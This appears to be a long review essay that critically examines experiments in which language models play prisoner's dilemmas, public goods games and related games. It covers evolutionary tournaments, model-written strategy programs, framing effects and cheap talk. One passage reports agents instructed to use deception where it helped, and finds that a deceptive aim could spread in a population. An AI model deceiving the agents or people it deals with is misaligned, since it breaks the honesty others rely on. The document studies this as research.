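Each tournament had five phases. The first six started with two copies of each of the twelve players, or 24 agents, and every agent played every other in each phase. After each phase, the number of copies N of a strategy changed according to the rule

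N′ = N × (F / F̄)²

where F is the strategy's average score per move and F̄ is the mean of these averages over all the strategies still present. Squaring the ratio strengthens selection. A strategy that scores 10% above the mean is due 21% more copies, and one that scores 10% below is due 19% fewer. The software then rounded to whole agents. If the total came out above 24, it removed copies of the lowest-scoring strategy, and if it came out below, it added copies of the highest-scoring one.

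Rounding has a large effect in a population this small. A strategy with two copies has to score about 12% above the mean to grow to three, and about 13% below it to fall to one. In the tournament with the newer models and a stopping probability of 25%, the population didn't change in five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe 25% as a sweet spot in which a mixed population is stable. But rounding would give the same result whenever no strategy's score differs from the mean by much more than a tenth, even if some strategies consistently scored worse and would have died out in a population of thousands.

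### Past the threshold for cooperation

The table shows how often each company's model cooperated and how many copies of it remained in the last phase. Each model started with two copies, except in the three-model tournament, where each started with four.

| Tournament | Gemini cooperated | OpenAI's model cooperated | Copies in the last phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, w = 10% | 63.1% | 80.9% | Gemini 2, OpenAI 2 |
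| Older models, w = 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% | Gemini 2, OpenAI 2 |
| Newer models, w = 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | Gemini 2, OpenAI 3 |
| Newer models, w = 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | Gemini 2, OpenAI 2 |
| Newer models, w = 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | Gemini 16, OpenAI 0 |
| Newer models, w = 10%, a random player added back each phase | 84.4% | 87.3% | Gemini 3, OpenAI 2 |
| Three models, w = 10% | 92.5% | 95.7% | Gemini 6, OpenAI 3, Claude 5 |

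The tournament with a 75% stopping probability is the most informative test of the theory. Pal and colleagues tested stopping probabilities no higher than 50%. At 75%, the continuation probability δ is 0.25, well below the threshold of one half, so no equilibrium contains a round of mutual cooperation. Gemini cooperated in 2.2% of its moves and OpenAI's model in 95.7%.

Gemini's behaviour fits the prediction that play should change as δ falls below one half. But there were no tournaments between 25% and 75%, so we can't tell whether it changed near that threshold.

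OpenAI's model did not adapt, and it cooperated in 95.7% of its moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros find it puzzling that the model cooperated more as matches became shorter, but the length of the matches explains much of this rate. At a stopping probability of 75%, a match lasts 1.33 rounds on average, so three quarters of all moves are opening moves and a player rarely has the chance to retaliate. Given the populations in the first two phases, tit-for-tat would have cooperated in roughly 92% of its moves. OpenAI's model played much as tit-for-tat would have: it never defected first, and when an opponent exploited it and the match went on, it retaliated in five cases out of six. Its opening move does conflict with the theory, because it still cooperated when nothing later in the game could justify doing so.

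The 95.7% cooperation rate is also based on few decisions. The paper reports a total of 194, but five defections in 194 decisions would give a rate of 97.4%. Five defections would give 95.7% if there were about 116 decisions, which is close to the number expected from two copies in two phases.

### What survival is evidence of

OpenAI's model died out after the second phase of that tournament, while Gemini grew to two thirds of the population. Payne and Alloui-Cros attribute this to Gemini correctly recognising that the game was close to a single encounter. But tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat died out at the same time as OpenAI's model, and the only survivor besides Gemini was suspicious tit-for-tat, with eight copies. That strategy always opens with defection, regardless of the stopping probability, so a player could survive this tournament without reasoning about how long the game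 would last. Gemini's change of opening move is better evidence of such reasoning. It opened with defection here, but it must usually have opened with cooperation in the longer games, or it could not have cooperated in 85% or 77% of its moves.

Gemini averaged 2.207 points a move over the whole tournament and OpenAI's model 2.171, but these averages cover different conditions, so their closeness doesn't show that the extinction was bad luck. OpenAI's model played only in the first two phases, when many opponents still cooperated. Gemini's average includes the last two phases, when every remaining opponent usually defected and a move earned little more than 1 point. Gemini ranked only fourth by average score, even though it took over the tournament. After the first phase it had doubled from two copies to four, which normally takes a score about 32% above the mean. The result at 75% is therefore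 probably not due to luck, since any player that opened with defection would have had the same advantage.

The smaller differences are less reliable, because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. With the newer models and a stopping probability of 10%, OpenAI's model finished with three copies and Gemini with two, although their average scores were 2.803 and 2.793. Payne and Alloui-Cros treat this as a case where being cooperative helped, but without repeated runs, nobody can tell whether a lead of one agent in 24 would recur. When Knight and colleagues repeated Axelrod's tournament, tit-for-tat lost more than a third of the runs, even though each pair of programs played five games averaging 151 rounds.

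The models' overall record was respectable but not outstanding. In the six tournaments with classic strategies, they ranked between fourth and ninth by average score. The Bayesian strategy did best in the 10% tournament with the newer models, growing from two copies to seven.

### Do the models have lasting styles?

Payne and Alloui-Cros also conclude that each company's models have a distinctive and persistent way of playing, which they call a strategic fingerprint. Like Pal and colleagues, they measured how often a model cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, but they used moves from real matches. They describe Gemini as ruthless, OpenAI's model as trusting and Claude as the most forgiving.

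One part of this is well supported, because OpenAI's model cooperated more often than Gemini in all seven tournaments. But the tournaments compared only two pairs of models, so they are weak evidence about the companies in general. Anthropic's models also differed in how forgiving they were. Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 62.6% of the time just after an opponent had exploited it, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 never did so in 50 answers that Pal and colleagues collected with a different prompt.

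The same model's rate of cooperation after being exploited also varied considerably between tournaments with the same 10% stopping probability. GPT-4o mini's rate was 15.5% in the ordinary tournament, 23.4% when a random player kept returning, and 47.3% against the other two language models. Gemini's rates were 3.4%, 11.0% and 9.1%. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret such changes as adaptation, and suggest that Gemini cooperated more in the last tournament once it recognised that its opponents were not simple automatons.

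The models had no memory of other matches and didn't know who else was in the population, so they could respond only to the moves in the current match. A fixed rule with a longer memory could produce the same differences. Suppose a player forgives one defection after a long run of cooperation but not a second in a row. It will look more forgiving against mostly cooperative opponents than against hostile ones, although its rule has not changed. The four averages can't distinguish this from a change of rule, because each one combines all histories that end in the same outcome.

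### Whether the written explanations drive the moves

Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models classify a 10% sample of the explanations. About 95% of Gemini's explanations mentioned the length of the game, compared with about 76% of those from OpenAI's model. In the sample from the 75% tournament, 146 of Gemini's 148 explanations mentioned it, compared with 3 of 10 from OpenAI's model.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that these explanations are part of how the models decide, rather than stories made up afterwards. A model writes the explanation and then the letter in a single answer, so the explanation is part of the text it uses to generate the letter. The explanations also vary with the moves. After a defection, OpenAI's model retaliated 76% of the time when its explanation discussed the opponent's likely behaviour, and never when it didn't.

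Payne and Alloui-Cros's most interesting evidence that the models' reasoning guides their moves comes from mistakes. In one match, each round had a 75% chance of being the last. Gemini calculated the expected length as four rounds instead of 1.33, reasoned that cooperation would be worthwhile over several rounds, and cooperated, which it rarely did in that tournament. In another match, OpenAI's model wrote that both sides had cooperated throughout, although its opponent had just defected, and it cooperated again. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the model would more likely have defected if it had chosen its move from the real record and invented an explanation later.

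Because the model writes its explanation before its move, the explanation can influence the move, but this order doesn't show how much it does. A model may already be much more likely to produce one letter than the other before it writes any explanation, and that initial leaning could lead to both a mistaken argument for cooperation and the cooperative move. The correlations have a similar weakness, because the explanation and the move both depend on the history of the match. An opponent's first defection and its tenth in a row both count as defections, but the tenth is more likely to prompt both a comment on the opponent and a retaliation. In the 10% tournament, Gemini cooperated at almost the same rate whether it mentioned the length of the game (87%) or not (85%).

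To settle the question, a researcher would have to change the explanation and keep the match history the same. In the example with the wrong expected length, one could correct the number, delete everything after it and let Gemini finish the answer. One could also insert an explanation from a 10% game into a 75% game, or measure the probability of each letter before the model has written anything. If changing the text changed the moves, the explanations would be causing them. Payne and Alloui-Cros report correlations and examples but no such experiment.

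Such an experiment would still not show how much of their reasoning the models had learned from the literature. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorisation helps little against random players, unknown endings and other language models, and that models trained on the same literature nevertheless play differently. That makes it unlikely that the models were simply reciting known games, but they could still be applying familiar advice to new situations. Gemini does this in its mistaken explanation, where it recommends tit-for-tat because the strategy has done well in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

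### What a copy inherits

Selection can explain why a behaviour spreads only if copies behave like the original. Within a single tournament they do, at least on average, because all copies of Gemini received the same prompt apart from the match history. Copies with the same history would therefore cooperate with the same probability. This mapping from histories to probabilities of cooperation is a strategy in the game-theoretic sense, even if nobody can write it down.

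A model's strategy lasts only as long as its prompt stays the same. Only the stopping probability in Gemini's instructions changed between the 25% and 75% tournaments, but Gemini went from a mostly cooperative strategy that held its own to an almost entirely hostile one that took over. Someone who copied the winner by switching to Gemini might therefore not get the winning strategy, because they would write their own prompt. Pal and colleagues found that even one extra sentence can reverse a model's opening move. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), which reports another tournament between models and classic strategies, includes a similar warning that instructions heavily influence how a model plays.

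Researchers also can't easily find out in advance what the copied strategy is. Each round of a prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so there are more than a million possible histories after ten rounds, and a researcher would have to query the model at least once for each.

A computer program avoids most of these problems. Given the same history, it makes the same move, or makes each move with the same probability, however anyone describes the game. People can also copy it exactly and test it against any opponent with almost no effort. It can still respond to the other player, as tit-for-tat does, because the history is one of its inputs, but its rule for responding stays the same.

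### Strategies that models write before play

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, used language models to write such programs. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe complete strategies in words, then had ChatGPT-4o translate them all into Python. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompt styles. The default prompt described the game directly, the second also had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy, and the third presented the problem as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds. Half of the conditions included noise, which gave each move a 10% chance of being reversed.

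The researchers then simulated a population of 12 agents with a Moran process, a standard model of selection in small populations. Each agent has an instruction (to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral) and draws one of the 25 matching programs for each match. At each step, all the agents play each other. The simulation then chooses one agent to copy, with a probability proportional to its total payoff. The copy inherits that agent's instruction and replaces an agent picked at random. This continues until all 12 have the same instruction. If payoffs made no difference, each instruction's probability of taking over would equal its share of the starting population.

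Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the procedure with four newer models, running each simulation 500 times instead of 100. The table shows how often the aggressive instruction took over with the default prompt.

| Model that wrote the strategies | Start one third aggressive | Same, with noise | Start two thirds aggressive | Same, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
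| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

From an even start without noise, aggression rarely won, because aggressive programs outscored cooperative ones head to head but earned less overall in a mixed population. In ChatGPT-4o's set, two cooperative programs playing each other earned 3.00 points a round each, while two aggressive ones earned 1.81. When an aggressive program met a cooperative one, it earned 2.09 and the cooperative program earned 1.55.

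The result changes when aggressors are common. With eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents, an aggressive agent plays seven other aggressors and a cooperative agent plays eight. Averaging the published payoffs over these opponents gives about 1.94 points a round for each of the three instructions. Selection therefore favors none of them at the start, which explains why aggression took over in 66% of the runs, almost exactly its starting share. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same calculation gives 1.51 for aggression and more than 1.8 for the other two, and aggression won much less often.

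Noise hurt cooperation. If two players always tried to cooperate, a 10% error rate would lower their average payoff only from 3 to 2.89. Retaliation causes a larger loss. Two tit-for-tat players answer each accidental defection with another, so they average 2.25 in the long run. The average for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative programs fell from 2.99 to 2.07, which is lower than the tit-for-tat average.

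Willis and colleagues suggest that noise also helps aggressors by hiding their intentions, since an opponent can't tell a deliberate defection from an accident. But most results in the table may have a simpler explanation. Noise brings the payoffs of the different instructions closer together, which weakens selection and moves the outcome towards the starting share. With the default prompt, no model's aggressive programs took over in more than one third of noisy runs from an even start or two thirds from an aggressive one. There are exceptions with other prompts, such as the real-world scenario, where Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive programs took over in 40% of noisy runs from an even start and 77% from an aggressive one. Noise seems to have given them a real advantage in that scenario.

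### Why these results don't measure a model's own inclination

When strategies started in equal numbers and games had no noise, cooperation was the most common outcome in 10 of Zúñiga Bolívar's 12 combinations of a model with one of three prompt styles. Strategies written under the neutral instruction came out narrowly ahead in the other two. Both papers describe this as a cooperative bias. But the simulations compare strategies that the researchers told a model to make aggressive or cooperative. If aggression rarely wins, it may be because the model wrote poor aggressive programs.

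The results for the newer models support this. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive programs cooperated in at most 2.5% of their moves, earned little more than 1 point a round and took over in 2% of the runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperated in 41% to 63% of their moves, earned 2 points or more a round and took over in 14% of the runs. The programs that defected most were the least successful, so a low rate of aggressive takeover doesn't show that a model avoids defection. The strategies written under the neutral instruction are better evidence of a model's inclination, and nearly all the models wrote strategies under that instruction that behaved much like the cooperative ones.

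Zúñiga Bolívar also finds that the company behind a model predicts the outcome better than the model's generation does, and sees the tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros as independent support. This conclusion seems too strong. With the default prompt, an even start and no noise, all the statistically significant differences were between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other models, including Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each company's model also translated its own strategies into code, so differences in programming skill could look like differences in strategy, as Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges. Rankings also change between games. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes studied a game in which players donate to one another over several generations. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that OpenAI's model came last in that game, behind Claude and Gemini.

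Running a simulation 500 times reduces the role of chance in which programs take over, but all 500 runs use the same 75 programs. A new set from the same model might give different results. An error in the paper's first version shows that the set of programs can affect the outcome. Two of Gemini 3.1 Pro's sets contained only 21 and 7 programs instead of 75. With complete sets, the most common outcome for one of them changed from neutral to cooperative.

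Cooperation did worse in larger groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write selfish and public-spirited programs for three games with many players. In one game, each player can keep 1 point or contribute it to a fund, which doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all players. A contributor gets back half a point from their own contribution in a group of four, but only 1/32 of a point in a group of 64. Players also see only how many others contributed, so they can't retaliate against a particular free-rider.

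The researchers simulated 512 users who copied more successful users' choice of model and instruction. A user with payoff a copies another with payoff b with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(b − a))). They set the selection intensity β to 1 and scaled payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, so the largest possible payoff gap raises the chance of copying only from 50% to 73%. Even with selection this weak, selfish programs came to dominate the larger groups, which left everyone worse off.

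### Programs that read each other

When strategies are written as code, players can show them to each other. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that takes the other player's program as input and chooses a move. In a program equilibrium, a concept Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, no player can gain by replacing only its own program.

This makes cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma with a single round. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Both then cooperate and earn 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1. Cooperation doesn't depend on later rounds, because the punishment happens in the same round. However, even a harmless difference, such as a renamed variable, makes the program defect. Other theorists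 have therefore designed programs that cooperate if they can prove certain facts about what the other program will do.

Using such programs well requires predicting behaviour from code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and strategy names removed, and 84% with all other meaningful names also replaced by random text. The models could therefore do more than recognise famous strategies by name, though they did worse on programs that involve chance.

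Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on Kimi K2 write programs to play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. The agents played ten such games in succession and could read the opponent's previous program before writing a new one. Some agents aimed to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to use deception where it helped. Their programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first game and much less later. The programs also became simpler, and the agents mostly settled on variants of tit-for-tat. Access to the code thus did not lead the agents to rely on the kind of program that makes cooperation possible in a single round.

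To find out which aims would spread, the researchers used replicator dynamics, a model of selection in a very large population. If xᵢ is the share of type i, its rate of change is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × (average payoff of type i − average payoff of the whole population).

A type's share of the population grows while it earns more than the population average and shrinks while it earns less. In a population of ChatGPT-4o's aggressive and cooperative programs, where a is the aggressive share, aggressive programs earn 1.81a + 2.09(1 − a) and cooperative programs earn 1.55a + 3.00(1 − a). The two are equal when a is about 0.78. If the aggressive share starts above that level, aggression spreads to the whole population, and if it starts below, cooperation does.

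Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found a similar split in their prisoner's dilemma, where a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive aim. In the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and can take each other's coins, plain payoff maximisation always took over. These results depend on average payoffs from ten runs with one model. They also describe the spread of an aim rather than a program, because each agent kept rewriting its code in response to its opponent. The calculation treats the payoff of each aim against each other aim as fixed. New matches would be needed to check whether agents in a mostly deceptive population would keep writing the same kinds of program.

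## The same payoffs described in different words

Classical game theory treats two games as the same if they have the same players, moves, information and payoffs. The players the theory describes would therefore ignore a game's name, the labels on its moves and the story around it.

People respond to how a game is described even when the payoffs stay the same. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had American college students and Israeli pilots play a prisoner's dilemma of several rounds, calling it the Community Game for some players and the Wall Street Game for others. About two thirds of the American students cooperated in the first round of the Community Game, compared with about one third in the Wall Street Game. People who knew the players had tried to predict who would cooperate, but their predictions didn't separate cooperators from defectors. They also expected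 the name to matter far less than it did.

A defender of the theory can reply that, in a game of several rounds, opening with cooperation can raise a player's total payoff if the partner is likely to return it. The word "community" gives the player some reason to expect that the partner will.

That answer doesn't work when one person decides alone, because there is no partner whose behaviour the wording could help to predict. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews experiments on the trade-off game, in which one person chooses between an equal division of money among three people and a division with a larger total. Labelling the larger total "more generous" made subjects more likely to choose it, and labelling the equal division "more fair" made them more likely to choose that.

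### Five stories and four games

In an early experiment, Lorè and Heydari (2023) compared how much the story and the payoffs influence language models' choices. Their paper, *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 on one-shot games with four different payoff orderings.

| Game | Payoffs | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Always defect |
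| Snowdrift | T > R > S > P | Do the opposite of the other player |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Do the same as the other player |
| Prisoner's delight | R > T > S > P | Always cooperate |

Each of the four games appeared in five stories: a summit between heads of state, a meeting of two chief executives, a conference on environmental commitments, a talk between colleagues competing for promotion, and a chat between friends looking for a compromise. Each model played each of the 20 combinations of game and story 300 times.

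Lorè and Heydari then scored each game and story by how much worse a statistical model predicts the choices without information about it. For GPT-4, the scores average 0.158 for the games and 0.049 for the stories, so the payoffs mattered about three times as much as the stories. For LLaMa-2, the averages are close, at 0.056 and 0.046. For GPT-3.5, the stories mattered about three times as much as the games, but both averages are below 0.01 because GPT-3.5 mostly defected in every combination of game and story.

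GPT-4's average hides one large exception. When the players were friends, it cooperated every time in all four games, including the prisoner's dilemma.

### Moral stories

Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, used stories that give the model a moral reason to cooperate. In their test suite, MoralSim, the model plays John, who in one story runs a company selling a household cleaner marketed as environmentally safe. In a month with 88 customers, John and his rival get 44 each if both use the safe formula. If only one switches to a cheaper, harmful formula, that company gets 66 and the other gets 22. If both switch, journalists expose them and each gets 30. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma.

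In a second story, two business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings honestly, and each can cheat by reporting zero. In a third, two AI companies can train their models on users' private data. A neutral version has no moral context. Backmann and colleagues also wrote each story as a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared fund. The model's partner either always cooperated or always defected. In half the conditions, the prompt included a warning that the model's character would go bankrupt if a month's earnings fell below 20. The prompts gave the model no explicit goal.

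Backmann and colleagues report that the moral stories raised cooperation in all nine models. GPT-4o's rate, for example, rose from 20.1% to 68.1%. These figures average the two games, but the effect is very different in each. The table therefore averages their published results for each game separately, combining the three moral stories. For the public goods game, the percentage is the share of the budget that the model contributed.

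| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, neutral | Prisoner's dilemma, moral | Public goods, neutral | Public goods, moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 50% | 32% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 34% | 57% | 32% | 95% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 38% | 47% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 24% | 24% | 73% |
| o3-mini | 33% | 16% | 7% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9% | 13% | 3% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 5% | 34% | 55% |
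| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 30% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 1% | 0% | 15% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the moral stories raised cooperation by more than 20 percentage points only in the two GPT-4o models. DeepSeek-R1 defected almost every time with or without the stories, and o3-mini cooperated half as often with them as without them. The o3-mini result is uncertain because each condition had only five runs. In the neutral version with a cooperative partner, o3-mini cooperated throughout in three runs and never in the other two.

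Backmann and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference between the games. The public goods game allows partial contributions, whereas the dilemma forces a choice between extremes. The prompt for the dilemma also has to list the harmful action as an option, which may make it look acceptable. If the second reason is right, part of the difference comes from wording.

The bankruptcy warning changes the incentives, so its effect can be compared with that of the stories. A company that cooperates with a defector gets a quarter of the customers, which is fewer than 20 whenever the market has fewer than 80. In the moral versions of the dilemma, the warning lowered GPT-4o's cooperation by 21 points, from 61% to 40%, and Claude's by 40 points, from 58% to 18%. The moral stories had raised GPT-4o's cooperation by 42 points and Claude's by 17. The stories' effect was about twice as large as the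 warning's for GPT-4o and less than half as large for Claude.

The moral stories add a broken promise, deceived customers or exposed private messages to the neutral version, so a player who cares about such things is playing a different game.

To test the effect of wording alone, Backmann and colleagues had GPT-4o write three paraphrases of each of two prompts, then ran GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on them. Cooperation rates differed from those under the original prompts by an average of 1.8 percentage points, even though one paraphrase described the use of private data as "unethical". But under the original prompts, three of the four combinations of model and prompt produced cooperation rates of 100% or close to zero. Mild rewording is unlikely to change such strong tendencies, so the test is weak evidence about cases where a model cooperates only some of the time.

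### Payoffs and personalities in FAIRGAME

FAIRGAME is software that runs the same game with different models, prompts and payoffs. In the paper *FAIRGAME* (February 2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues used it to test Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a GPT-4 model in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. The payoffs were penalties, so lower numbers were presumably better. If one player defected and the other cooperated, the defector received no penalty and the cooperator received a penalty of 10.

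| Version | Penalty when both cooperate | Penalty when both defect | (T − R)/(T − P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Conventional | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| Harsh | 5 | 8 | 0.63 |

The last column gives the minimum chance of another round needed to sustain cooperation under grim trigger, treating the penalties as negative payoffs. On average, all four models cooperated most in the mild version and least in the harsh one, as the formula suggests. Strictly, the formula applies only to games with an uncertain end. These games all lasted ten rounds, although the models knew this in only half of the conditions.

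The researchers also told each model that it was either cooperative or selfish. Pairs of selfish players mostly defected, with little variation between games. In another test, they gave one player the identity of Adolf Hitler and the other that of Mahatma Gandhi. The Hitler player consistently betrayed the Gandhi player, who consistently cooperated. Assigning an identity could therefore determine every move, while changing the payoffs only shifted the average. However, telling a model to be selfish is more like giving it a goal than describing the same game in different words.

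The order of the options may also have affected these results. FAIRGAME labels defection Option A and cooperation Option B, as does a later extension by Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*. MoralSim's dilemmas always list the cooperative choice first. A model that favours the first option would therefore appear uncooperative in FAIRGAME and cooperative in MoralSim. Swapping the options in half of the games would reveal this bias, but neither study reports varying the order.

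### Promises before play

Players can also send each other messages. Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't change the payoffs or bind the sender. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, cheap talk should make no difference to players who want only points. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player promises or does, and even a player who plans to defect has a reason to promise cooperation.

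Cheap talk can help in a stag hunt because cooperating is the best reply to cooperation, so a player who expects the others to cooperate has no reason to break its own promise to do so. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, let four models exchange one word each before playing a stag hunt. In groups containing Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, cooperation rose from 0% to 96.7%. In groups made up of two pairs of related models, it rose from 52.2% to 100%. These effects are very large but compatible with the theory, because cooperation by all four players was already an equilibrium and the messages only had to help the models reach it.

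Madmoun and Lahlou also tried messages in a ten-round public goods game in which players could pay to punish each other. When the fund multiplied contributions by 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but average earnings fell from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that players who announced cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment, but only punishment can account for the lower average. Exploitation only moves tokens from one player to another, and every contributed token added 0.6 to the group's total.

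With a multiplier of 4.0, messages raised contributions from 55% to 100% and earnings from 457.9 to 480.0. If the four players share the fund equally, as in the standard game, this multiplier removes the dilemma, because a player gets back exactly one token for each token contributed. The rise in earnings, about 5%, is also surprisingly small. Under the standard rules, players who contribute everything earn about 50% more than players who contribute 55%, before any punishment.

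Neither of these games tests the prediction that talk makes no difference in a single prisoner's dilemma. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, July 2025) did test it, with GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. Each player sent one message before each move, in games of either one round or ten. With messages, Llama 4 Maverick's penalties fell in most conditions, including single rounds, but rose when the prompt was in Vietnamese. GPT-4o's penalties generally rose slightly. Llama 4 Maverick's lower penalties in single rounds conflict with the prediction, but the models had again been told to be cooperative or selfish. Friendly messages may have reminded a model of its assigned character without persuading it that the other player would cooperate.

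In the ten-round games, Llama 4 Maverick defected more after the first round when it couldn't send messages, and cooperated more steadily when it could. GPT-4o gradually moved towards defection with or without messages. The effect of messages on Llama is easier to reconcile with the theory, because a message can influence what a player expects in later rounds.

The same experiment included the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to choose the same option but disagree about which one is better. GPT-4o's coordination improved markedly over ten rounds without messages but only slightly with them, even though cheap talk could help in this game. Models may therefore fail to use messages well even when their interests largely coincide.

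### What the words change

When a model plays differently because the same payoffs are described in different words, it may have misunderstood the rules in one version. It may also have recognised a textbook game and recalled the standard answer, or the words may have changed what it was trying to achieve. These explanations predict different results when researchers change the experiment.

To check whether a model understands the payoffs, a researcher can ask it, under each wording, how many points each player gets after each pair of moves. If the answers are equally accurate but the play still differs, misunderstanding is an unlikely cause. Fontana and colleagues gave their models a comprehension quiz, but it did not compare different stories.

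GPT-3.5 probably misunderstood some of the games that Lorè and Heydari gave it. It often defected in the prisoner's delight, where defecting earns less whatever the other player does. Lorè and Heydari raise the possibility that it defected out of spite, to make the other player lose. But GPT-3.5 also made many basic arithmetic errors in its explanations, so confusion seems more likely.

Researchers can disguise a game to test whether a model is recalling a standard answer. In the original FAIRGAME study, Buscemi and colleagues turned the prisoner's dilemma into a story about plane crash survivors on an uninhabited island who decide whether to hunt together, and replaced the numerical payoffs with consequences such as starvation. They report that cooperation stayed high, but they give no percentages and elsewhere describe defection as the usual outcome. The models identified the story as a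 prisoner's dilemma when asked directly.

The disguise therefore failed, and Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models' play reflects recognition of the game or a general inclination to cooperate. The models could name the game when asked, but they may not have recognized it while playing. The new story also replaced the original payoffs, so even a change in play would have been hard to interpret.

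A better test keeps the familiar appearance but changes the payoffs so that the textbook answer is wrong. Lorè and Heydari come close to this by using the same five stories for all four of their games. GPT-4 always cooperated in the prisoner's delight, so it wasn't simply defecting in anything that looked like a dilemma. But it mostly defected in snowdrift, as it did in the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting in snowdrift can be sensible for a player who expects the other to cooperate, but in its explanations GPT-4 often treated other games as variations of the prisoner's dilemma. This suggests that it was partly relying on a familiar example.

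If the wording changes the model's aim, giving it the same explicit goal in every version should remove most of the effect. Backmann and colleagues gave no goal, so their models had to infer from the story what mattered. When the partner always defected and there was no bankruptcy warning, GPT-4o chose the safe cleaner 80% of the time but honoured the contract only 7% of the time. The averages for all nine models were 29% and 12%, and no model honoured the contract more often than it chose the safe cleaner.

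If the models had classified both stories as a prisoner's dilemma and given the same standard answer from memory, they would have played them alike. The difference in play makes more sense if the models were responding to who would be harmed. Cheating on the contract hurts only a partner who is already cheating, whereas the harmful cleaner damages the environment whatever the rival does. This evidence is indirect, because the stories also differ in other ways, such as whether the players are partners or competitors.

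GPT-4's cooperation between friends is harder to classify. Its explanations put the long-term relationship ahead of the immediate payoff, although the game's description gave no reason to do so. The cooperation may reflect concern for the friend, or it may result from misreading the rules to mean that the two would play again.

A stated goal may also act as a hint about what the researcher wants, as it seems to have done for three models when Pal and colleagues told them to maximise their points. A convincing experiment would combine a quiz, altered payoffs and the same stated goal for every story, but none of these studies does.

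### Utility that depends on the description

If wording changes what players want, theorists could add it to the utility function. In the usual approach, a person's utility depends on the payoffs x, which may include other people's payoffs as well as their own. Capraro and colleagues call such preferences outcome-based. They argue that economists also need language-based preferences, in which utility depends on both the payoffs and the description d:

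u(x) becomes u(x, d).

If utility depends only on the payoffs, u(x), two descriptions of the same payoffs always have the same utility. Such a function can include generosity, envy and a dislike of inequality, but none of these explains why people choose a different division of the money when only the labels change. If utility also depends on the description, u(x, d), a person can prefer the equal division when it is labelled "more fair" and the larger total when it is labelled "more generous", and still be maximising utility.

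*Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024) describes an experiment with the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide some money and the other has to accept. When the receivers could choose which instructions the dictators would see, a significant proportion chose wording that was likely to earn them more. These receivers judged the effect of wording better than the people who underestimated how much the name "Wall Street Game" mattered.

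If u(x, d) can assign a separate utility to every description, any choice maximises utility under some function, so the theory predicts nothing unless researchers specify in advance how a description will affect utility. Capraro and colleagues suggest moral judgment as one possible link between the two. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division of money and the other can reject it, in which case both get nothing. People reject offers more often when the option is labelled "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when it is labelled "reducing the proposer's ...", and the experimenters traced the difference to what people saw as morally right.

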